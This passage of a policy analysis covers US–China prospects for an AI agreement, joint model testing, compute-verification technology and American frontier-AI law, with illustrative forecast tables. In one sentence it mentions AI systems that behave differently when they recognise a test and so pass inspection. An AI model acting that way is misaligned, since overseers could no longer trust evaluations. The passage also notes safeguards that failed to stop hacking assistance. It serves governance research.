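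Gaps of this size would matter in a treaty. Suppose governments agreed that a model must answer acceptably at least 85% of the time before release. A model that scored 90% in English and 78% in Mandarin would pass if the United States tested it in English but fail if China tested it in Mandarin.

A government can sign a declaration on safe AI without revealing anything, but a serious joint test shows other governments which dangers its experts look for and how well they can measure them. If the test covers models from the government's own companies, it also shows what those models can do and where their safeguards fail. A rival could exploit the weaknesses, or train its next model on the test questions so that the model scores well without being any safer. Even friendly governments worry about this. Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold sensitive details, such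 as test data on cyberattacks and biological hazards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The language exercise revealed much less. The two models came from Google and the French company Mistral, the published results do not show which model was which, and the test questions are public. A government could join a similar exercise by committing only some staff time, so joining would be weak evidence of whether it wanted a treaty.

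### The network and its exercises

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members met in San Diego in December 2025, changed the network's mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

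The new name drops the word "safety", and the work is closer to laboratory science than to regulation. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide for independent evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. This narrower purpose might make it easier to admit China, since members can compare testing methods without agreeing on policy. But national interests still matter. The American member, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), promised in February to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026).

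The network held its first joint exercise in November 2024 and the language exercise in February 2025. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the testers used two AI graders this time to better check the grading. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues still counted only three published exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026).

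There is no public evidence that China has taken part in any of the network's testing exercises. No Chinese body is among the participants named for the second and third exercises, and Australia ran a separate check of the Mandarin results. There is also no public record of a Chinese observer, or of researchers from Chinese institutions working on an exercise, although closed meetings might leave no record. China's absence is weak evidence of what Beijing wants, because the network left China out at its outset, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The United States is also missing from both lists of participants, even though it is a member.

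If China did join an exercise, its role would matter more than the fact that it joined. Adan and colleagues classified what each member did and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from checking answers to writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model. Forecasters would learn a great deal about Chinese testing if a Chinese team designed tests for dangerous capabilities and ran them on Chinese models, but almost nothing if it only translated prompts.

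### Testing inside China

China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. According to Tsinghua University, its eight founding institutions include Tsinghua itself, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Tsinghua also reports that the association's chair, Xue Lan, described it at one of its meetings as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and China's representative in talks with other institutes.

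The association is in practice a coalition. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the association's Chinese name literally means "network" and that its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. It can host talks and draw on members that already evaluate AI systems for risks, such as CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. It has no evident power to make a company hand over a model or to commit the Chinese government to anything. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expected it to face substantial challenges at home as well as geopolitical tension.

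CAISI cannot compel companies either, but it has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as Tanner and colleagues note. Similar agreements with leading Chinese developers would make the Chinese association a far more useful partner.

China's domestic guidance on AI safety includes the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, in which the standards committee TC260 classifies risks and sets out measures for developers, service providers and users. A research centre under the industry ministry has also been recruiting companies to build a national safety benchmark because it considers current frameworks inadequate, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. *Abandoned?*, from the newsletter ChinAI, checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks after their launch and raised the possibility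 that their creators had dropped them, although developers may still run them privately.

In July 2026 CAICT launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at a Geneva summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The initiative calls on organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks. The ITU had already published a standard for assessing models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes its steps, which run from setting requirements and preparing data to testing, analysis and possible publication. Laboratories that follow all of these steps could still disagree about which results are dangerous.

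The Geneva initiative requires little of China and would bring Chinese methods to a wider audience, so a government with no interest in limiting AI would probably have backed it too. The same applies to a March 2026 deal in which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Eclipse Foundation, a European open-source group, agreed to adapt a Chinese evaluation project for European users (APP's *China, Eclipse Foundation sign AI evaluation deal aimed at Europe*).

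Much less is public about how Chinese developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, asserts that American developers evaluate their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers do neither. This is a sweeping claim from someone who wants to restrict Chinese models. Outside tests that found weak safeguards lend it some support. In CAISI's tests, for example, one DeepSeek model never refused to assist with hacking or online scams. But a weak safeguard does not prove that the developer ran no tests, since the company may have found the weakness and released the model anyway.

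### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test many Chinese models without China's cooperation, because developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights, the files needed to run them. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the model performed about as well as an American one released eight months earlier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, and some of them were not public, so a developer could not easily have trained a model to pass them. But DeepSeek cannot check the secret tests. A joint exercise would have to solve this problem, perhaps by having a third country write the hidden questions.

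In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. They tested whether K3 could turn 41 software flaws into attacks. CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

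Such findings are useful for safety, but they also help the United States compete with China. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared its models with American ones on security and cost, and also on adoption, which is not a safety property, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The Just Security essay goes further and proposes using published test results as the evidence for barring American firms from hosting Chinese models. A Chinese official who read it would have good reason to refuse American testers access to an unreleased model.

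China could also make outside testing harder. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models. If they impose them, foreign evaluators will need China's permission, and granting it would be far more informative than tests that China cannot prevent.

### What each side wanted in September

Before the September 2026 talks, China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks, according to Quartz, while the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. In Geneva two years earlier, however, the United States had sent technical experts and China had sent diplomats.

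The American request dealt with attacks as they happen rather than with testing a model's abilities before anyone misuses it. Chen reported that Washington was worried about a future Chinese model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, and wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models through their outputs. China may have expected to learn more from a technical exchange than it revealed, since American evaluators had worked with stronger models. If so, its request was a smaller concession than it looks.

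The talks on 20 September produced a proposal for incident alerts (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). The proposal was closer to the American request. Testing came up again on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government has publicly confirmed such an exchange.

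The United States may find it hard to share much. Tanner and colleagues note that the June executive order on early access to models does not directly mention testing. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role, and sets up a classified process for choosing which models to cover.

### Shared methods, or a way to avoid commitments

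Optimists can argue that a treaty limiting dangerous models needs an agreed way to identify them. The 1963 test ban, for example, covered only the kinds of test that both sides thought they could detect. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests work on loss-of-control risks and on systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test. Such systems would undermine any treaty that relied on testing, because a model could pass an inspection and then behave differently in use.

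Sheehan also says that technical exchanges could improve safety without immediately requiring binding limits on both sides. A sceptic would say that governments like these exchanges because they don't have to accept limits yet. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the same event that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He cited differing views of the risks and a lack of the data needed for such negotiations. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

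Both readings can be true, because testing may be almost essential to an agreement and still attract governments that don't want one. Suppose the chance of an official exchange of testing methods by the end of 2027 is 80% if an agreement will be reached by 2030 and 50% if it won't. The exchange would then raise a 5% estimate of the chance of an agreement to only 7.8%, but its absence would lower the estimate to 2.1%.

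The evidence so far fits the sceptical reading better. China has offered shared benchmarks and the United States has offered best practices, but neither offer gives outsiders access to a model. Joint tests could supply some of the data that Lewis says are missing, but only if they measured the capabilities a treaty would limit and both governments accepted the results.

### From shared benchmarks to unreleased models

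The table ranks five forms of testing cooperation by how much each would expose. The probabilities are illustrative and again start from a 5% chance of an agreement by 2030.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance if an agreement is coming | Chance if none is | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and foreign organisations publish a shared benchmark | 98% | 95% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
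| American and Chinese officials exchange testing methods | 80% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| Both governments run the same tests on one open-weight model and publish the results | 45% | 10% | 19% | 3.1% |
| They jointly test a leading released model from each country for dangerous capabilities | 25% | 3% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Each lets the other's testers examine an unreleased model | 10% | 0.5% | 51% | 4.5% |

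Governments that reach a later row will probably have already reached the earlier ones, so forecasters should count only the most demanding event that has happened.

Access to unreleased models seems a long way off. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results of safety tests they had run on each other's released models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both efforts concerned public models, even though the companies are both American and work under the same laws. Rival governments would probably find it much harder to give each other access to models still in development. A monitored connection would reduce the risk of theft, since testers could question a model without receiving a copy. But Adan and colleagues note that many rigorous audits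 need more than a model's answers. A test safe enough for both governments to accept might therefore be too shallow to support a treaty.

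## Technology for checking compliance with an AI agreement

A joint test can show what one model does, but not whether a government is secretly training another. To limit frontier models, the parties would need a way to check what happens in each other's data centres. Researchers have proposed many methods, from counting chips by hand to security hardware that is still being designed.

### What a checker must observe

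An agreement could limit where advanced chips are, what they do, or how large a training run may be. Checking a rule about location only requires knowing where each chip is. Checking a rule about use, such as one that lets a data centre run finished models but not train new ones, requires evidence of what the chips compute. Checking a limit on training size requires both, plus a record of how long the chips ran.

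Researchers usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> a second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements that cap training runs at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At full speed, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest cap in 28 hours and the highest in a little over three years. Real training is less efficient, so it would take longer. A checker could enforce the highest cap by watching the largest sites, but would have to watch many small ones to enforce the lowest.

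*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides compliance checking into confirming that declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Success at one of these tasks does not make up for failure at another. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once relied heavily on inspecting declared nuclear facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

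### Registries and inspections

A chip registry would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) argued that a registry is practical because very few factories make these chips. No complete registry exists. American export filings record how many chips a company has shipped to a customer over time, but not how many are in a given building today.

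Inspectors can visit a data centre and check the serial numbers of its chips against a registry. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too costly for routine use. They also describe cheaper options, including fixed cameras and live video tours in which an auditor tells the staff where to point the camera. Another option is a random return request, which requires the owner to send a specified chip to a nearby embassy within a day or two. This would cause little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, the yearly replacement rate was about 0.45%.

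Even on-site inspections can fail. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had deceived inspectors during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend testing whether equipment works rather than only reading its labels.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors cannot examine every chip, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose 1% of a country's chips hold evidence of a forbidden training run. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds none is 0.99, and the chance that 300 such chips all hold none is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one with evidence is therefore:

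**1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%**

If 1% of chips hold evidence, 459 inspections would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as that share stays the same. But a run of a fixed size uses a smaller share of a larger stock. If it used 1,000 chips out of 10 million, the share would be 0.01%, and 300 inspections would have only a 3% chance of finding one. Inspectors would need to examine about 30,000 chips to raise that chance to 95%.

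The calculation depends above all on a complete registry, because inspectors can only sample chips they know about. If there were a 20% chance that a violator had used only unlisted chips, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 76%. The sample must also be random, and the owner must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose.

Every chip involved must also hold evidence that inspectors can read. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a trace of its work at random moments, about once every ten days. About 95% of the chips used for a full month would then hold at least one trace, which lowers the chance of detection slightly, to 94%.

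Finally, the calculation leaves out false alarms. If one innocent chip in 1,000 looked suspicious, 300 inspections in an honest country would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. An agreement would need a way to settle doubtful findings before either side accused the other of cheating.

Shavit estimated that detecting a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world, within a month and with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. Shavit assumed there were 10 million fast chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. The organisation would still be small by the standards of arms control, but its inspectors would need access to private and military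 data centres in every participating country.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between them. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

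The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it can't provide information about chips in transit or storage. It also can't show what a chip is computing. Avellar and Grunewald note that a well-resourced opponent might distort the measurements, and suggest using them as a first warning that triggers a video or on-site inspection.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put it at less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) cites the same study but gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is tiny next to Nvidia's revenue.

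Nvidia already has a product that checks the location of AI chips. It announced the monitoring tool, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an option for customers. A year later, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use it outside the United States. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS, the American export control agency.

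### The Chip Security Act and China's objection

Congress may turn this company policy into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 and is one of the three chip bills in the annual defence package. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The department could choose signal-delay checks, periodic on-site audits or one of a few other options. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. If owners could predict the visits, the sampling calculation above would not apply.

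Industry has given mixed accounts of whether the requirement is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet it. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account. Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence suggests that Foster was right about at least part of the technology.

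China regards such features as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20 chip, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A location check can work without letting anyone control the chip, but a Chinese user cannot easily confirm what software signed by an American company does. China's objection applies more strongly to proposals for remote shutdown. Ansari considers these politically speculative, because many states would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their computers.

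The American bill is a poor model for a treaty, even if a treaty could use the same technology. It would check chips the United States exports but not those in American data centres, and the results would go to American officials. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement is still a chance to test methods that an agreement could later use. This is plausible for the engineering, but if Chinese companies come to associate location checks with American control, they will have another reason to buy domestic chips, which Nvidia's tool does not cover.

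### Proving what a chip computed

Knowing where the chips are does not show whether they trained a forbidden model. Shavit's answer is a kind of flight recorder, which would work in four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) held in the chip's memory.
2. The software computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, and stores it.
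3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. An inspector reads the hash from a sampled chip and asks for the matching transcript. The two sides then confirm in a secure facility that this training would have produced those weights.

The inspector would learn how large the run was and whether it broke a rule, without taking away the developer's data or model. But the method cannot cover older chips that lack the security features it needs, or stop anyone from copying a finished model. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

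Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems, and three years later Ansari still listed proof of training among the methods that need basic development. Engineers have begun to build parts of it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that repeats declared computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to check whether the results match.

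### Recognising work from power use and network traffic

If a data centre's operator withholds its records, a checker may still learn something about its computing from the outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by one H200 chip 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

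That accuracy would still produce many false alarms if training were rare. If 1% of the samples from a monitored site came from training and the software misclassified 3% of both training and non-training samples, three out of four alarms would be false. Measurements for a whole building are even harder to interpret. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the detection software classified all five non-training loads examined as training. A treaty would also have to deal with operators who want to mislead the checker. Gargiulo and Kulp included attempts at disguise in their experiments, but Ansari had found that nobody had yet systematically tested this kind of classification against evasion.

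A newer paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), includes experiments with a detector based on separate recordings of the declared work on the same chip. A checker would then only need to look for departures from what the operator had declared, which may be easier than recognising every possible kind of training.

Network monitoring examines the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every cable between the chips and the outside world. The device would send the checker only hashes of the traffic, while the operator kept the full data. The checker could later pick records at random, and the operator would have to show in a secure facility that they came from declared work. By the same sampling formula as for chips, if 0.1%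 of records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The design does not require both sides to trust any single processor, which matters when each suspects the other's suppliers. It needs guards or cameras to make sure no other connections exist, and it cannot directly detect secret work whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

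### Tamper-evident hardware

The most ambitious plan is to build compliance checks into the hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put a secure processor beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure. This processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data, count its operations and apply the rules the parties had agreed on. The parties could change the rules later without replacing the chips. Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys or disable the chip.

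A fully working FlexHEG could show that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model. However, no enclosure can be guaranteed to withstand a government that has the hardware in its own building. Ansari argues that enclosures should be required to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals and cameras do, rather than to prevent it completely. An inspector who found a broken seal would not know what the chip had done, but would have reason to ask the owner for an explanation.

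### Finding hidden data centres

The methods described so far apply only to chips or buildings that the checker knows about. Satellites can find large unknown sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, software analysing satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Small sites look too much like ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records have a similar limit, and using them usually requires help from local power companies.

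Sales records provide more complete information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Other sources could probably account for all but about a million of the rest. These remaining chips are probably spread among many owners, and a site that held them all would be very hard to hide. But a million chips as fast as the H100 could in theory exceed even the 10<sup>27</sup> ceiling in 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider hidden capacity the weakest point of any agreement, and expect this weakness to grow as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

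A large secret project needs engineers, builders and managers, any of whom might report a violation that satellites miss. If 500 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 99%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. In reality the chances are not independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once.

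Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to start without new technology, but are unsure how effective they would be. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, an American draft law from June 2026, would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but it would not protect an engineer in China. An international programme would need a safe way for employees to report to an outside body, and probably a promise of asylum.

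### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | Whether listed chips are where their owner says | Chips missing from the list | Inspections in use; full registry a proposal |
| Signal delay | That a running chip is within a certain distance | What the chip is doing | Product |
| Logs and repeated computation | Which training run produced a saved trace | Work on chips without logs | Proposal, with a pilot under construction |
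| Workload classification | Whether a chip appears to be training a model | Whether that training is allowed | Laboratory prototype |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic matches declared work | Work whose results stay inside | Proposal, with parts in a pilot |
| FlexHEG | Whether a chip has followed agreed rules | Anything about chips without the device | Proposal |
| Satellite and energy data | Where large data centres are | Small sites, and what any site computes | Product |
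| Whistleblowers | Possibly any violation | That silence means compliance | Ready to use, but untested for an AI treaty |

Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs the closest thing to a field test. According to Amodo, Lucid has fitted checking equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to break the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

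Estimates of how long the technology will take to be ready vary widely. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues set no date, but warn that the technical methods will probably remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, 2024) that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari cites a much longer estimate for meters built into new chips, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread.

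Much of the gap comes from whether engineers adapt old chips or wait for new ones to replace them. A programme for new chips that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement signed by 2030 would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections, added devices and people.

### Whether verification is the bottleneck

Some researchers and AI company staff believe that better technology would make an agreement possible. Harack and colleagues argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check compliance. They cite the INF Treaty, which new methods for verifying missiles helped make possible. Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the American government in July to help build tools for slowing AI development. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the workers said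 that the necessary tools did not yet exist and called for an international effort to develop them.

Scher and Thiergart found most of the technical methods unready, but argue that access can often substitute for technology. This is the best reason to doubt that technical progress should change the forecast much. Two governments that trusted no chip or sensor could still send people to count machines and install cameras. The INF Treaty fits this argument. American inspectors watched what left a missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Soviet decision to let them in mattered at least as much as their equipment.

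Political will looks like a tighter constraint than technology in 2026. If technology were the main obstacle, governments should already have made the agreements that are easy to check. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify joint AI projects and exchanges of knowledge about risks today, if they accepted some danger of misuse. But the United States and China have agreed only on a dialogue and an incident channel without published rules.

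But mature hardware takes time to develop, even when governments want an agreement. If a serious accident in 2028 persuaded both governments to act, they would have to use whatever verification technology engineers had finished by then. Just as the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, an AI agreement made in a hurry might cover only the largest data centres. Verification technology is more likely to affect what an agreement covers than whether the two governments want one, although a treaty that covered too little might not be worth signing.

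Laboratory progress should move the forecast only slightly, because researchers will continue their work whether or not a treaty is coming. Steps that need the consent of both governments should move it much more.

### Milestones for a forecast

The probabilities below are illustrative and start from a 5% chance of an agreement by 2030. The last row uses the same figures as the invented data-centre visit in the first section.

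| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance if an agreement is coming | Chance if none is | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American law requires location or inventory checks on exported chips | 85% | 80% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| An independent team tries to break a complete checking system and reports that it held | 60% | 45% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Washington or Beijing funds a large programme to verify international AI rules | 40% | 15% | 12% | 3.6% |
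| Both governments publish a common specification for a trial | 30% | 5% | 24% | 3.7% |
| Inspectors from each country take part in a trial at a data centre in the other | 20% | 2% | 34% | 4.1% |

Such a trial has a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo mentions as an inspiration for work on AI verification. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, and two years later both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. An AI version could begin with one rack of older chips and a harmless model, so that neither side risked its secrets. The trial would be stronger evidence if each side brought its own instruments, tried to find faults in the other's and published a joint account of what had failed. A demonstration by two companies from friendly countries would test the same equipment but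 would reveal little about whether the United States and China would let each other's inspectors in.

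## American law on frontier AI, and whether it must come first

A trial inspection at an American data centre would need the owner's permission, because no federal law obliges an AI company to admit inspectors, whether American or Chinese. No federal law sets safety rules for frontier models either. Some advocates of a treaty conclude that the United States must pass such a law before it can make credible promises to other countries. If they are right, action in Congress would be a better signpost than any summit.

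### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and they may not punish employees who warn of dangers. They must tell the state's emergency office about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

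New York's RAISE Act became law that December and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois enacted a third law in 2026. All three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

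*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying its law will have consequences around the world. They could affect the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, for example. If the two governments promised to notify each other of incidents within 48 hours, the United States could easily break that promise, because a company may lawfully wait 15 days before reporting an incident to California, and the report goes to a state office rather than the federal government.

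### The fight over preemption

AI companies and many Republicans want preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot repeal those laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in June 2026. Their draft of the Great American AI Act offered federal rules in return for a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state frontier laws. Under the draft, state attorneys general could still have sought penalties, but the federal government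 could have frozen any such lawsuit by filing its own (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, cosponsored by Trahan. The bill still aimed at uniform national standards (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). That summer's AI hacking incidents changed the debate. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory federal standards and independent audits that would leave states free to go further (ARI (2026)). Others still supported preemption. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono (2026)) that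 a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing and that only a law overriding them would help.

None of this produced a statute. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bipartisan bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) but did not get a date for one.

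### An executive order and an accord

President Trump acted without Congress on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary 30-day early access to models. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The classified process for choosing the models measures their hacking abilities.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the result a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims mandatory licensing. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the order could obstruct the joint testing that an agreement would need.

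On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

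The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

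The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and then wait years for the report. The accord mentions that laws may follow, but an administration that wanted to avoid binding rules would also have had good reason to arrange the accord. If the accord was 70% likely in futures with an international agreement by 2030 and 75% likely in futures without one, it lowers a 5% estimate of the chance of such an agreement to 4.7%.

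### Three bills and a ban

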